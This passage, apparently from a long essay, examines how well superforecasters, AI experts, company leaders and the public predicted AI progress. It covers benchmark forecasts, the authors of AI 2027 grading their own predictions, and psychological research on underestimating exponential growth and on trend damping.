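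The respondents expected far too much change on one question. They forecast that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but the share rose from about 0.4% to 0.6%.

### Ajeya Cotra's scored predictions

Ajeya Cotra, whose 2023 review collected researchers' surprise at GPT-4, finished third in the survey. Her 2020 forecast, Biological Anchors, is well known for underestimating the pace of AI progress. It estimated when companies would have enough computing power to train an AI that matches people. Her median was in the 2050s, about twenty years too late according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* She was nearly right about the growth in computing power, but she assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient a year, and the rate turned out to be about 200%.

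For 2025 she made a smaller error in the other direction. In Planned Obsolescence she writes that she overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath, where OpenAI announced o3 about a week after she answered. Her revenue forecast of about $17 billion was much too low. She notes that this is the opposite of the usual belief, which is that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI will be.

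In January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The record at the time was 4 hours and 49 minutes, and the trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours. She set her median above the trend because progress seemed to have sped up. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Less than two months after her forecast, she called her median much too conservative in a follow-up in Planned Obsolescence (2026). Her median allowed for only one more doubling from 12 hours in the remaining ten months, although horizons had been doubling almost twice a year.

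Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours. The evidence for this revision was noisy, since the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours and METR had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, doubts that her colleagues can create tasks long enough to measure horizons through the end of the year, so nobody may ever be able to check the 100-hour figure.

She had also listed ten tasks and gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each of five by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance for each of the other five. In August she scored these forecasts in Planned Obsolescence (2026).

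| Area | Task with an 80% chance | Status, 13 August | Task with a 20% chance | Status, 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done |
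| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguable |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The number of milestones reached supports this only weakly. About 60% of the forecast period had passed. If the monthly chance of completing each unfinished task stayed constant, as in the earlier coup example, a task with an 80% chance over the whole period had a 62% chance of being done by then, and a task with a 20% chance had a 13% chance. On that assumption, the expected total was 3.7 tasks out of ten, and she found two clear successes and two arguable ones. But AI improves during the year, so more of the successes should come late, and four by August, counting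 the arguable ones, would be somewhat ahead of schedule.

The scoring is also subjective. Cotra relied heavily on two AI models to judge the tasks, and readers disagreed with her about the mathematics paper. They accepted that AI had proved new results but doubted that it could explain them well enough to write the paper. She had also chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

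### The authors of AI 2027 grade themselves

Other forecasters expected too much. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over programming at a leading company early in 2027 and far surpasses human abilities by the end of that year. Lifland, who co-wrote it, had underestimated progress on MATH in 2021.

In early 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025. For each quantity, they estimated how fast the real world had moved compared with the scenario, so that 100% meant on schedule and 50% meant half as fast. The overall pace was about 65%. They averaged within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Averaging the 15 directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Most of the scenario's qualitative descriptions were on schedule.

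Even a pace of 65% does not mean the authors' own forecasts were wrong by that much, because they chose 2027 as the single most likely year and their median dates were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance to 2027, 20% to 2028, 15% to 2029 and 40% to later years. The most likely year is 2027 but the median is 2029, so the forecaster expects events to run behind a scenario set in 2027.

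In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Part of the rise may be because they dropped the old predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025. Their largest error was about public attention to AI, which AI Digest's respondents had overestimated. They had also wrongly expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026.

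The AI Futures Project's forecast dates for advanced AI became later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. One milestone it tracks is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and to November 2027 in August. Lifland's August median was January 2030, with a 10% chance of it coming before June 2027 and a 10% chance of it coming after October 2070.

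Then faster progress surprised them too. On 5 November 2026 METR published a report by four researchers who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), mostly because AI was doing some of the work. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that this speed-up is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, the speed-up from AI had been far behind the scenario's other measures. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer thezvi reports that Kokotajlo had given such an acceleration about a 4% chance.

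Everyone who wrote the update now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland's previous median was about 2030. The 2027 date is itself a forecast, so it cannot yet count as evidence that the earlier one was too slow.

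Outsiders also cannot check much of the evidence behind it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data, saying it was proprietary and could help competitors. The estimate also measures progress by scores on well-specified tests. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such tests exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google on real research work, where AI handles much shorter tasks than the scenario or extrapolations of METR's time horizons would suggest. At OpenAI the gap grew between June and October 2026. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, and METR studied only Anthropic, so they may disagree partly because they looked at different companies.

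### Todd's ranking of the groups

Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. His *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares forecasts from several groups with what happened over the next 18 months. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In his view, a reader who took the leaders' "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

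His main source for forecasts by superforecasters, experts and the public is LEAP, which he joined in August 2025. He compares each group's forecast with the latest result, including for questions whose deadlines have not passed. His table of results, including his own forecasts, would look roughly like this.

| Question | Other forecasters | Todd | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Mostly lower than Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
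| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | About 3 hours | 6 hours | About 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% | Range included the result | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters; OpenAI and Anthropic) | $225 billion (leading companies) | $100 billion by July 2026 (OpenAI and Anthropic) |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers) | 7% chance by the end of 2027 | Claimed in September 2026, not yet confirmed |

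The FrontierMath score shows that AI has passed the 75% that LEAP's median expert expected by 2030, which GPT-6 Astra's result on the hardest tier had left uncertain. AI Digest's respondents also did well compared with Todd. Around the start of 2025, their median forecast was 40% for the end of that year, while in August 2025 Todd predicted 32% for the end of 2026.

The mathematics forecast comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict the progress in mathematics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed his forecast as "pure fantasy".

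Nearly everybody underestimated revenue. The AI 2027 scenario projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. In January, Cotra forecast $110 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2026, which also looks too low because two of them together had reached $100 billion by July. Todd thinks his own forecast of $225 billion may prove too high.

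The ranking depends on the choice of questions. Most of them concern quantities that rose quickly, which favors a group that habitually expects more change. Superforecasters did better than experts on the laboratory trial and on climate technology, so adding questions of that kind would narrow the gap or reverse it. Todd also notes that most forecasters, including him, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic output or employment.

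Unresolved questions also favour optimists, as they do in LEAP's early results. Which group expects faster progress also varies between questions. On the 80% time horizon, LEAP's superforecasters expected faster progress than its experts.

Company leaders are the hardest group to compare with the others. They choose what to predict and often leave the terms vague. They also see unreleased models and have a commercial interest in sounding confident. They could predict six months for something that takes 18, which is a large error, and still be closer than LEAP's median expert, who allowed about five years for a rise on FrontierMath that took about one. The finding that most groups underestimated how fast AI capabilities would improve is better supported than the exact order of the groups.

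Todd says he made his own errors because AI progress had sped up in 2024 and he did not know whether the faster pace would last. He often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. Armstrong and colleagues recommend this method, called trend damping, for unstable series, but the faster trend continued. Todd had stopped damping by the end of 2025, and he says his forecasts were more accurate afterward.

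## How does expecting little change produce a large error on a benchmark?

Forecasters who underestimated AI benchmarks usually expected scores to rise. Hypermind's participants predicted that the best MATH score would nearly double in a year, from 6.9% to 12.7%, but it reached 50.3%. A forecaster can miss by that much by starting from the latest score, adding a modest gain and treating a sudden jump as very unlikely.

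### From the latest score to the forecast

The latest record is a natural starting point for a forecast because anyone can look it up. The forecaster then adds an expected improvement, often based on recent systems' gains. According to Epoch AI, respondents in AI Digest's survey who gave middling forecasts for the machine-learning benchmark RE-Bench tended to rely on past rates of improvement, though it was not always clear which data they used.

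A reasonable forecast can still be far too low if a new method suddenly raises the score. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that ordinary progress will take a score from 7% to somewhere between 8% and 16%, and a 20% chance that a new method will take it to about 50%. The median forecast is 13%. If the forecaster doubles the chance of a new method to 40%, the median rises only to about 15%. The median stays within the range expected from ordinary progress until the jump becomes more likely than not.

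A median that turns out much too low is weak evidence of bias by itself, and the top of the forecaster's range is more informative. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance to a score of about 50% must also have a 95th percentile of about 50%. The 90% range of Hypermind's participants ended below the MATH result, so they had given jumps too little weight.

As with coups, a jump is more likely over a longer period. A new method with a 20% chance of arriving each year has a 59% chance of arriving within four years. The median forecast for next year should therefore be close to the current score, while the median forecast for four years ahead should include the jump.

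### Why scores stand still and then surge

Some benchmark problems require many correct steps in a row. Suppose each problem takes ten steps, one mistake spoils the answer, and mistakes are independent. A system that gets each step right 50% of the time solves 0.1% of the problems. At 60% it solves 0.6%, or three problems on a test of 500. The score then climbs quickly, to 11% at 80% per step, 35% at 90%, 60% at 95% and 90% at 99%. A system can improve a great deal before its score rises much, and a small further improvement can then raise the score by most of its range.

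The result is an S-curve, which is nearly flat at the bottom and top and steep in the middle. The standard version is the logistic curve, in which the odds of a correct answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) grow by a constant factor each year. In the example below, the odds start at 1 to 99 and grow sevenfold every year. The trend forecast adds the previous year's gain in points to the latest score.

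| Year | Odds | Score | Gain over the year | Trend forecast made a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1.0% | | |
| 1 | 7 to 99 | 6.6% | 5.6 | |
| 2 | 49 to 99 | 33.1% | 26.5 | 12.2% |
| 3 | 343 to 99 | 77.6% | 44.5 | 59.6% |
| 4 | 2,401 to 99 | 96.0% | 18.4 | 122.1% |

The same rule produces forecasts that are 21 points too low in year 2, 18 points too low in year 3 and impossibly high in year 4, even though the underlying progress follows the same pattern throughout.

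Some respondents to AI Digest's survey expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to follow this shape, climbing quickly to a ceiling they put at about 90%. Scores stopped at 80.9%. Progress on a benchmark can slow at any point where the remaining problems are much harder.

Those points are hard to locate in advance. About a quarter of FrontierMath's problems were at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level. Epoch AI's reviewer reasoned that a system that could solve most graduate-level problems might score close to 75%, and he thought a forecast that high for the end of 2025 would have been reasonable. The best score was 40.7%. He later concluded that the three levels did not cleanly separate the problems AI could solve from those it couldn't, partly because systems can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument.

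### The anticipated share of change

A single number can express how much of an actual change a forecaster expected:

anticipated share of change = (forecast − starting value) / (result − starting value)

A value of 0 means the forecaster expected no change, and 1 means the forecast was exactly right. A value between 0 and 1 means the forecaster expected too little change, and a value above 1 means they expected too much.

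On Cybench, AI Digest's respondents expected a rise of 27 points and the score rose by 47, so the forecast rise was 27/47 = 0.57 times the actual rise. On SWE-bench Verified, they expected the score to rise from 55% to 88% and it reached 80.9%, which gives a ratio of 33/25.9 = 1.27. AI Digest did not publish these ratios, which are calculated from its figures.

The share depends heavily on the starting value. It is 1.77 when measured from 71.7%, the record after OpenAI's o3. Neither 71.7% nor 55% is the right starting value for everyone, because the organisers updated the reference figure only several weeks after the survey opened, and some respondents still reasoned from 55%.

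On FrontierMath, where o3 raised the record from 2% to 24%, the share was about 0.2 for people who answered before the announcement and about 1.6 for those who answered afterwards. The new starting value was also in some doubt, since the 24% came from OpenAI's own evaluation and the highest score Epoch AI recorded for o3 was about 18.7%.

The measure is also unstable when little changes. AI Digest's respondents forecast public concern about technology to within 1.5 percentage points, but their anticipated share of change is 6.6 because the actual rise was only about a quarter of a point. The measure is undefined if the result equals the starting value.

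### The same forecasts in log-odds

A rise from 50% to 55% and a rise from 94% to 99% are both five percentage points, but the first cuts errors from 50 problems in a hundred to 45, and the second cuts them from six to one. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the proportion of correct answers, reflect this difference. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, lower scores have negative log-odds, and each doubling of the odds adds 0.69. The rise from 50% to 55% adds 0.20, and the rise from 94% to 99% adds 1.84. A logistic curve becomes a straight line on this scale.

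On MATH, the starting score was 6.9% (log-odds of −2.60), the forecast was 12.7% (−1.93), and the result was 50.3% (0.01). Hypermind's participants therefore expected the log-odds to rise by 0.67, but the actual rise was 2.61, so the anticipated share is 0.26. The table compares the two scales for all the forecasts.

| Forecast | Start | Median forecast | Result | Share in points | Share in log-odds |
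|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| MATH, June 2023 | 6.9% | 21% | 69.6% | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| MATH, June 2025 | 6.9% | 52% | 94.8% (by January 2025) | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| SWE-bench Verified, before o3 | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.27 | 1.44 |
| SWE-bench Verified, after o3 | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.77 | 2.07 |

In percentage points, the error in Hypermind's forecast for 2025 was about a quarter of the error in its forecast for 2022, but in log-odds it was more than half. Part of the apparent improvement comes from the maximum possible score, which kept the actual score from rising at its earlier pace and let the forecasts partly catch up. The underestimate on MATH and the overestimate on SWE-bench Verified appear on both scales.

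Log-odds understate gains near the top of a benchmark if the highest achievable score is below 100%. If the practical ceiling on SWE-bench Verified is about 90%, as some respondents thought, a forecast of 88% means solving nearly everything that can be solved. Dividing every score by 0.9 before taking log-odds raises the anticipated share from 1.44 to 1.92.

Progress in log-odds is not always steadier than progress in points. On MATH, log-odds rose by about 2.1 a year up to June 2022, 0.8 over the next year, and 1.4 a year from then until the start of 2025. A forecaster who assumed a straight line in log-odds would also have made large errors. Points are better for measuring how many tasks a system can do, while log-odds are better for judging whether progress has sped up.

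### Experiments on exponential growth

Near the bottom of an S-curve, the score grows almost exponentially, multiplying by a nearly constant factor each period. Psychologists have repeatedly shown that people underestimate this kind of growth.

In the best-known experiment, from 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a few values of an exponentially growing series and asked for a later value. Nine in ten gave less than half the correct number. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, summarise the results with a formula. If the true series is e^(bx), people extrapolate as if it were (αe^(βb))^x, where β is the proportion of the growth rate that people take into account and α is their general willingness to give large numbers. For most people, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph.

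A series of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 for the years 1971 to 1975 reaches 22,026 in 1980 if it keeps growing at the same rate. Someone with a β of 0.20 and an α of 1 would predict about 400.

Timmers and Wagenaar then gave falling series to 35 students in Utrecht. The students who predicted a value for 1980 did much better than people had with rising series. Their median β was between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter answered almost correctly. A falling series changes most at the start, where people can see it, and can't go below zero, while a rising exponential series has its largest changes still to come.

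More data did not help people extrapolate exponential growth either. Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, gave 128 psychology students in Leiden three, five or seven values from the same curves. Among students told that the values covered five years, those who saw three values gave answers about three times as high as those who saw seven. This is probably because people judge growth from the differences between neighbouring values, which are smaller when the values are closer together. If forecasters treat benchmarks the same way, someone who sees a small new record every month would expect less progress than someone who checks once a year, but nobody appears to have tested this.

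In the first study of *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each day from 17 to 21 March 2020. Their estimates were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. These errors were about the recent past, so the participants would have started any forecast with the wrong trend.

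The scale of a graph affects how well people predict exponential growth. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people each answered questions about 20 graphs of an epidemic. They underestimated most when the graph had a linear axis and the epidemic was more advanced. With a logarithmic axis, on which exponential growth is a straight line, predictions were much more accurate in at least some conditions. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people on scatterplots and found that they extended straight lines precisely and with almost no bias. So the errors seem to come mainly from the curvature.

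Real forecasters have to judge whether growth will continue, but the participants in all of these experiments did not. Wagenaar and Timmers told their students to assume that the process "goes on uninhibited", which made the exponential answer correct by definition. Nobody could assure Hypermind's participants that progress on MATH would continue that way.

### Experiments on trend damping

People also expect too little change in straight trends, at least when the trends are steep. The simplest explanation, and the one that looks most like status quo bias, is that they start from the last value and adjust too little. Harvey and Reimers tested this explanation in three online experiments (*Trend Damping*, 2013).

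The first study analysed the answers of 662 people, who each looked at 20 graphs of a company's sales over 50 periods and predicted the next eight. Some curves were accelerating, while others were straight or levelling off. Participants generally forecast too little growth for the steeper curves, and the error was larger when the data were noisier. But they forecast too much growth for the curves that were levelling off most sharply. Always staying too close to the last value can't explain this, because it would make forecasts too low on every rising curve.

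The other graphs people saw also affected their forecasts. Harvey and Reimers showed everybody the same two accelerating curves, mixed with flatter curves for one group and mostly with steep ones for the other. The group that saw flatter curves gave lower forecasts for the two shared curves. The result held in the second experiment, in which 299 people in Britain forecast straight lines and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

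In the third experiment, each person saw only one graph, so no other graphs could influence their forecasts. The 965 people included in the analysis still forecast too little growth for straight and accelerating series, and too much for series that were levelling off. Harvey and Reimers conclude that people have learned from experience how fast things usually change and pull their forecasts towards that rate.

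In 1983 Gideon Keren asked people in Canada and Israel to extend a table of exponentially rising food prices. Both groups underestimated the later prices, but the Israelis underestimated them by much less, which Keren attributed to their experience of higher inflation.

This explanation fits the record on AI better than simple attachment to the latest score does. Forecasters who have spent years on political questions have seen many flat series, so they would expect a steep one to flatten. People who follow AI closely have seen many steep series, and AI Digest's respondents did expect a larger share of the change than Hypermind's participants had. But Harvey and Reimers leave open whether experience in one subject affects forecasts in another. Their participants were also members of the public who spent a few minutes on the task, and superforecasters might be better at noticing that a series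 is unusual.

The experiments also offer a reason for narrow ranges. In Lawrence and Makridakis's *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals*, 350 business students forecast 18 series and gave a range for each. When a series was more random, they widened their ranges less than a standard statistical method did. If a forecaster does the same with a benchmark that moves in jumps, many results will fall outside the range.

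### When damping is sensible

A forecaster who predicts less growth than a trend implies can argue that most trends do slow down. Animal populations and tumours grow quickly at first and then run short of resources, and the spread of new technologies also tends to follow an S-curve. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, note that logistic models may fit such processes better than exponential ones over the long run, because something always limits the growth.

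The statistical evidence supports this reply. In 1985 Gardner and McKenzie compared ordinary and damped trend forecasts on 1,001 real series, and damping improved the longer-range forecasts. A later forecasting competition with 3,003 series confirmed the result. Harvey and Reimers point out that damping looks like a mistake in laboratory studies because researchers generate artificial series whose trends never weaken.

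That advice holds on average over many series, but a benchmark forecaster has information that the average doesn't take into account. A biologist usually doesn't know in advance how large a population can become, whereas the maximum score on a benchmark is public, so a forecaster who sees a score of 7% knows it is still far below the maximum. In the example curve, damping the trend by half makes the forecast worse near the bottom and better near the top. It lowers the forecast for year 2 from 12.2% to 9.4%, when the actual score is 33.1%, and the forecast for year 4 from an impossible 122.1% to 99.8%, when the actual score is 96.0%.

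Forecasters don't always take a benchmark's maximum score into account. Some survey respondents forecast average scores on RE-Bench above 1.82, the highest possible, although anyone could calculate that limit from the survey's background material. Epoch AI's reviewer suspects that they never considered it. But scores can also stop rising well below an official maximum.

### What counts as the status quo?

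When a quantity has been rising fast, even the trend forecast is ambiguous, because it depends on the scale. In June 2022 the best MATH score had just reached 50.3%, up from 6.9% fifteen months earlier. A forecaster could have assumed that any of the following would stay the same for another year.

| What stays the same | Forecast for June 2023 | Anticipated share of change |
|---|---|---|
| The score | 50.3% | 0 |
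| The recent pace in points | 85% | 1.80 |
| The recent pace in log-odds | 89% | 2.01 |

The result was 69.6%, about halfway between the lowest and highest forecasts, and Jacob Steinhardt's damped extrapolation of 71% missed it by only 1.4 percentage points. A year earlier, forecasts of only a modest rise on the same benchmark had been badly wrong.

In 2022, a forecaster could have treated either the current score or the process raising it as the status quo. A forecaster who expected the score to stay the same could have argued that developers can make an improvement such as Minerva's voting only once. One who expected the trend to continue could have replied that the causes of such improvements were still in place. Companies were spending more on language models, more researchers were working on them, and when one method ran out they could look for another.

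The choice of starting period causes similar problems for extrapolation. After o3, the record on FrontierMath had risen by 22 points within about a month of the benchmark's release. At that pace it would have reached 100% in about four more months, but it rose by only 17 points over the following year. Before o3, forecasters had hardly any history to extrapolate, and the first MATH forecasters had the same problem in 2021.

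Quantities without a ceiling are even harder to forecast. METR's time horizon can keep doubling for as long as AI systems improve, and nobody knows where it would level off. Harvey and Reimers note that logistic growth at first looks the same as exponential growth, so we cannot tell from past values of the time horizon whether LEAP's experts were right to expect slower doubling after 2026. To justify that forecast, they would need a reason to think that money, computing power or new ideas will become harder to obtain.

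## Is it status quo bias, or something else?

A person who habitually expects too little change should make that mistake about climate technology as well as about AI. If superforecasters underestimated progress only in AI, the cause may be something other than status quo bias. They may have known too little about the subject, or given ranges that were too narrow. The organisers may have asked about quantities that were unusually likely to jump. Or the forecasts may have been reasonable and the outcome unlikely.

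### Does the error appear in every subject?

The XPT's superforecasters expected far too much change in climate technology, so they were not simply assuming that everything would stay the same.

LEAP's panelists also expect AI to keep growing. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expects AI to use 7% of US electricity by 2030, about seven times its current share. In the panel's fourth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the total capacity of the world's largest data centres, which was 36 gigawatts in 2024. The median forecast for 2030 was 92 gigawatts among experts and 86 among superforecasters.

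In that wave, the experts did predict almost no change on one question, the share of new hires at 15 leading technology companies who have a year of experience or less. That share is about 7%, down from 15% in 2019 and 2023. The median expert expected it to be 7.8% in 2040, and the median superforecaster expected 10%.

In a milder version of the explanation, forecasters pull every prediction towards a typical rate of change, as people did in Harvey and Reimers' experiments on trend damping. They would then underestimate fast change and overestimate slow change, which matches the XPT's results on AI and climate technology.

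However, an unbiased forecaster would produce the same pattern. Suppose that ten technologies each have an even chance of growing by 10% or by 30% next year, and nobody can tell in advance which will grow faster. The best forecast for each is 20%. If five grow by 30% and five by 10%, that forecast will be too low for the five fast ones and too high for the five slow ones. The institute singled out AI and climate technology in its summary of the XPT after the results were known, so this effect may explain part of the contrast. A fairer test would group the questions by something forecasters could see in advance, such as their subject.

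### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

Prieto (2023) grouped questions this way in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, had commissioned the forecasts from Metaculus in 2019 and offered prizes for accuracy. Some questions had deadlines six months away and others more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had a clear answer.

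For each question, Prieto found the percentile at which the result fell in the crowd's final distribution. If the crowd had given a 30% chance to values below the result, the result fell at the 30th percentile. If the crowd is unbiased and well calibrated, results should fall evenly across all percentiles. Results clustered at high percentiles mean AI progressed faster than the crowd expected, and results clustered at low percentiles mean it progressed more slowly. On measures where a lower number is better, Prieto reversed the scale.

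Over all the questions together, he found no evidence of bias. The picture changed when he separated them by subject.

| Subject | Example of a question | What the crowd expected |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a test of text or image processing | Too little progress |
| Computing power | Performance per dollar of the best graphics chip | Too much progress |
| Publications | Number of new papers in a branch of machine learning | Too much progress |
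| Economic indicators | Market value of certain technology companies | Slightly too much, but within chance |

The difference between benchmarks and the other subjects was statistically significant, though there is some doubt about the economic indicators. The crowd looked unbiased overall because its errors ran in opposite directions. The overall test was also not very sensitive. With 69 results, it detects a problem only when the share of results below some percentile differs from the expected share by about 16 points or more. A quarter of the results could have fallen below the 10th percentile without the test detecting a problem.

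This tournament is the clearest evidence against a general status quo bias. Its crowd overestimated counts of new papers and performance per dollar, which usually rise, so it expected too much growth. The same site's crowd, competing for the same prizes, expected too little growth on benchmarks, though.

Prieto doubts that some of these measures are good guides to AI progress. One question about computing power covered the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers over six months may depend on when conferences set their deadlines. Graphics chips also became much more expensive in this period because the pandemic disrupted supply and cryptocurrency miners bought large numbers of them. The higher prices lowered performance per dollar, so part of that overestimate came from a temporary shock. Prieto adds that nobody else had checked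 his analysis thoroughly, and that most of the forecasts came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT.

He also scored the forecasts with a logarithmic rule, under which 0 means that a forecast did no better than an even spread of probability over the allowed range. The crowd averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all Metaculus questions about quantities. About 70% of the forecasts scored above 0, but that share alone doesn't show that the crowd did badly, because even a perfect forecast doesn't always beat an even spread. For example, the total of two dice can take 11 values, and a perfect forecast of it beats an even spread only when the total is between 5 and 9, which happens two-thirds of the time. The low average is more informative. It may be low because AI was harder to predict than the site's usual subjects and because many of these questions closed more than a year before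 their result.

If the underestimates came from a fixed trait, earlier forecasts about AI should show them too. Prieto found no bias in 34 questions from a smaller Metaculus series of late 2019 and early 2020, with top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts as participants. He also cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions, which found weak evidence that forecasters had expected too much progress. Neither set was large enough for strong conclusions about benchmarks alone. The division between benchmarks and other measures has not lasted, because nearly every group has underestimated AI companies' revenue since 2025.

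### Did superforecasters know too little about AI?

In the XPT, experts did better than superforecasters on all four AI results, but their forecasts for the three benchmarks were still too low. Ignorance of AI therefore explains at most part of the error.

The XPT's experts may not have known much about AI. Peter McCluskey took part as a superforecaster and was more worried about AI than most of the others. In his account, which Astral Codex Ten quotes at length, he writes that he seemed to know as much about AI risk as any expert he met. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the 169 participants. The organisers seemed to have chosen experts who had respectable publications on one of the tournament's risks. Among those who answered an optional question about the most computing power used in an AI experiment, McCluskey counted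 33 superforecasters, two experts on AI and five experts on other subjects.

Another participant, from the opposite side, broadly agreed with McCluskey's criticism in a comment on Astral Codex Ten, but wrote that most of the people worried about AI had only a surface understanding of machine learning and had not engaged with serious objections to their views. Both complaints can be true, and if neither camp knew the technology well, the difference between them is a poor measure of how much knowledge helps.

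McCluskey's account also suggests that the forecasts were low partly because many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was the kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. This reason is distinct from both ignorance and a general preference for the status quo. He says that someone who follows AI through headlines would see 75 years of exaggerated promises, with human-like AI always about 30 years away. Sceptics also recalled that the internet had done less for economic growth than its supporters predicted. Superforecasters learn to reason from comparison classes, and the class they chose here was past promises about AI and other technologies. A comparison with how quickly systems had mastered earlier benchmarks would have supported higher forecasts.

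McCluskey tried to get sceptics to look more closely and mostly failed. His main success was with someone who thought machines could not understand cause and effect. He referred that person to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. He gives some ordinary reasons why discussion changed so little. The organisers spread the debate over 59 questions, the website made new comments hard to find, and most of the useful discussion ended after a couple of weeks.

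In one case, discussion may have made the experts' forecast worse. McCluskey reports that the AI experts lowered their forecast for the cost of the largest AI experiment in 2030 from $10 billion to $180 million, close to the superforecasters' figure. By the summer of 2023, he had seen an estimate that Anthropic might spend up to $150 million on its next model. The debate led the experts to discard information reflected in their early forecast, though the question will not resolve until 2030.

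*XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares forecasts from the tournament with estimates by the research group Epoch AI. The table shows the paper's figures for algorithmic improvement converted to yearly multiples.

| Quantity | Epoch AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current spending on a large training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
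| Yearly gain from better algorithms | 1.6 to 4.5 times | 1.2 to 1.6 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times |

The experts' estimate of current spending matched Epoch AI's, while the superforecasters' estimate was well below it, which looks like a difference in knowledge. But both groups expected spending to grow far more slowly than Epoch AI did. Over eight years, the superforecasters' highest growth rate would turn $35 million into about $81 million, while Epoch AI's lowest would turn $60 million into more than $600 million. The comparison combines experts on all risks, so it does not show what AI specialists alone believed. Epoch AI's ranges are also estimates, and actual growth could fall outside them.

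In LEAP, Murphy and colleagues report that superforecasters and experts mostly agree, and that experts tend to expect more progress where the two groups differ. There are also no systematic differences among computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists. If technical knowledge strongly affected these forecasts, computer scientists should forecast differently from economists.

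The superforecasters sometimes expect faster progress than the experts do, as with the 80% time horizon and AI's results on ForecastBench. In the Forecasting Research Institute's eighth wave, both groups gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

The superforecasters have also moved further than the experts since LEAP began. The panel rates AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale that the statistician Nate Silver created, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the average among superforecasters who answered both times rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, so the gap halved. This is consistent with superforecasters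 catching up with what experts already knew, but it does not show that either group has become more accurate.

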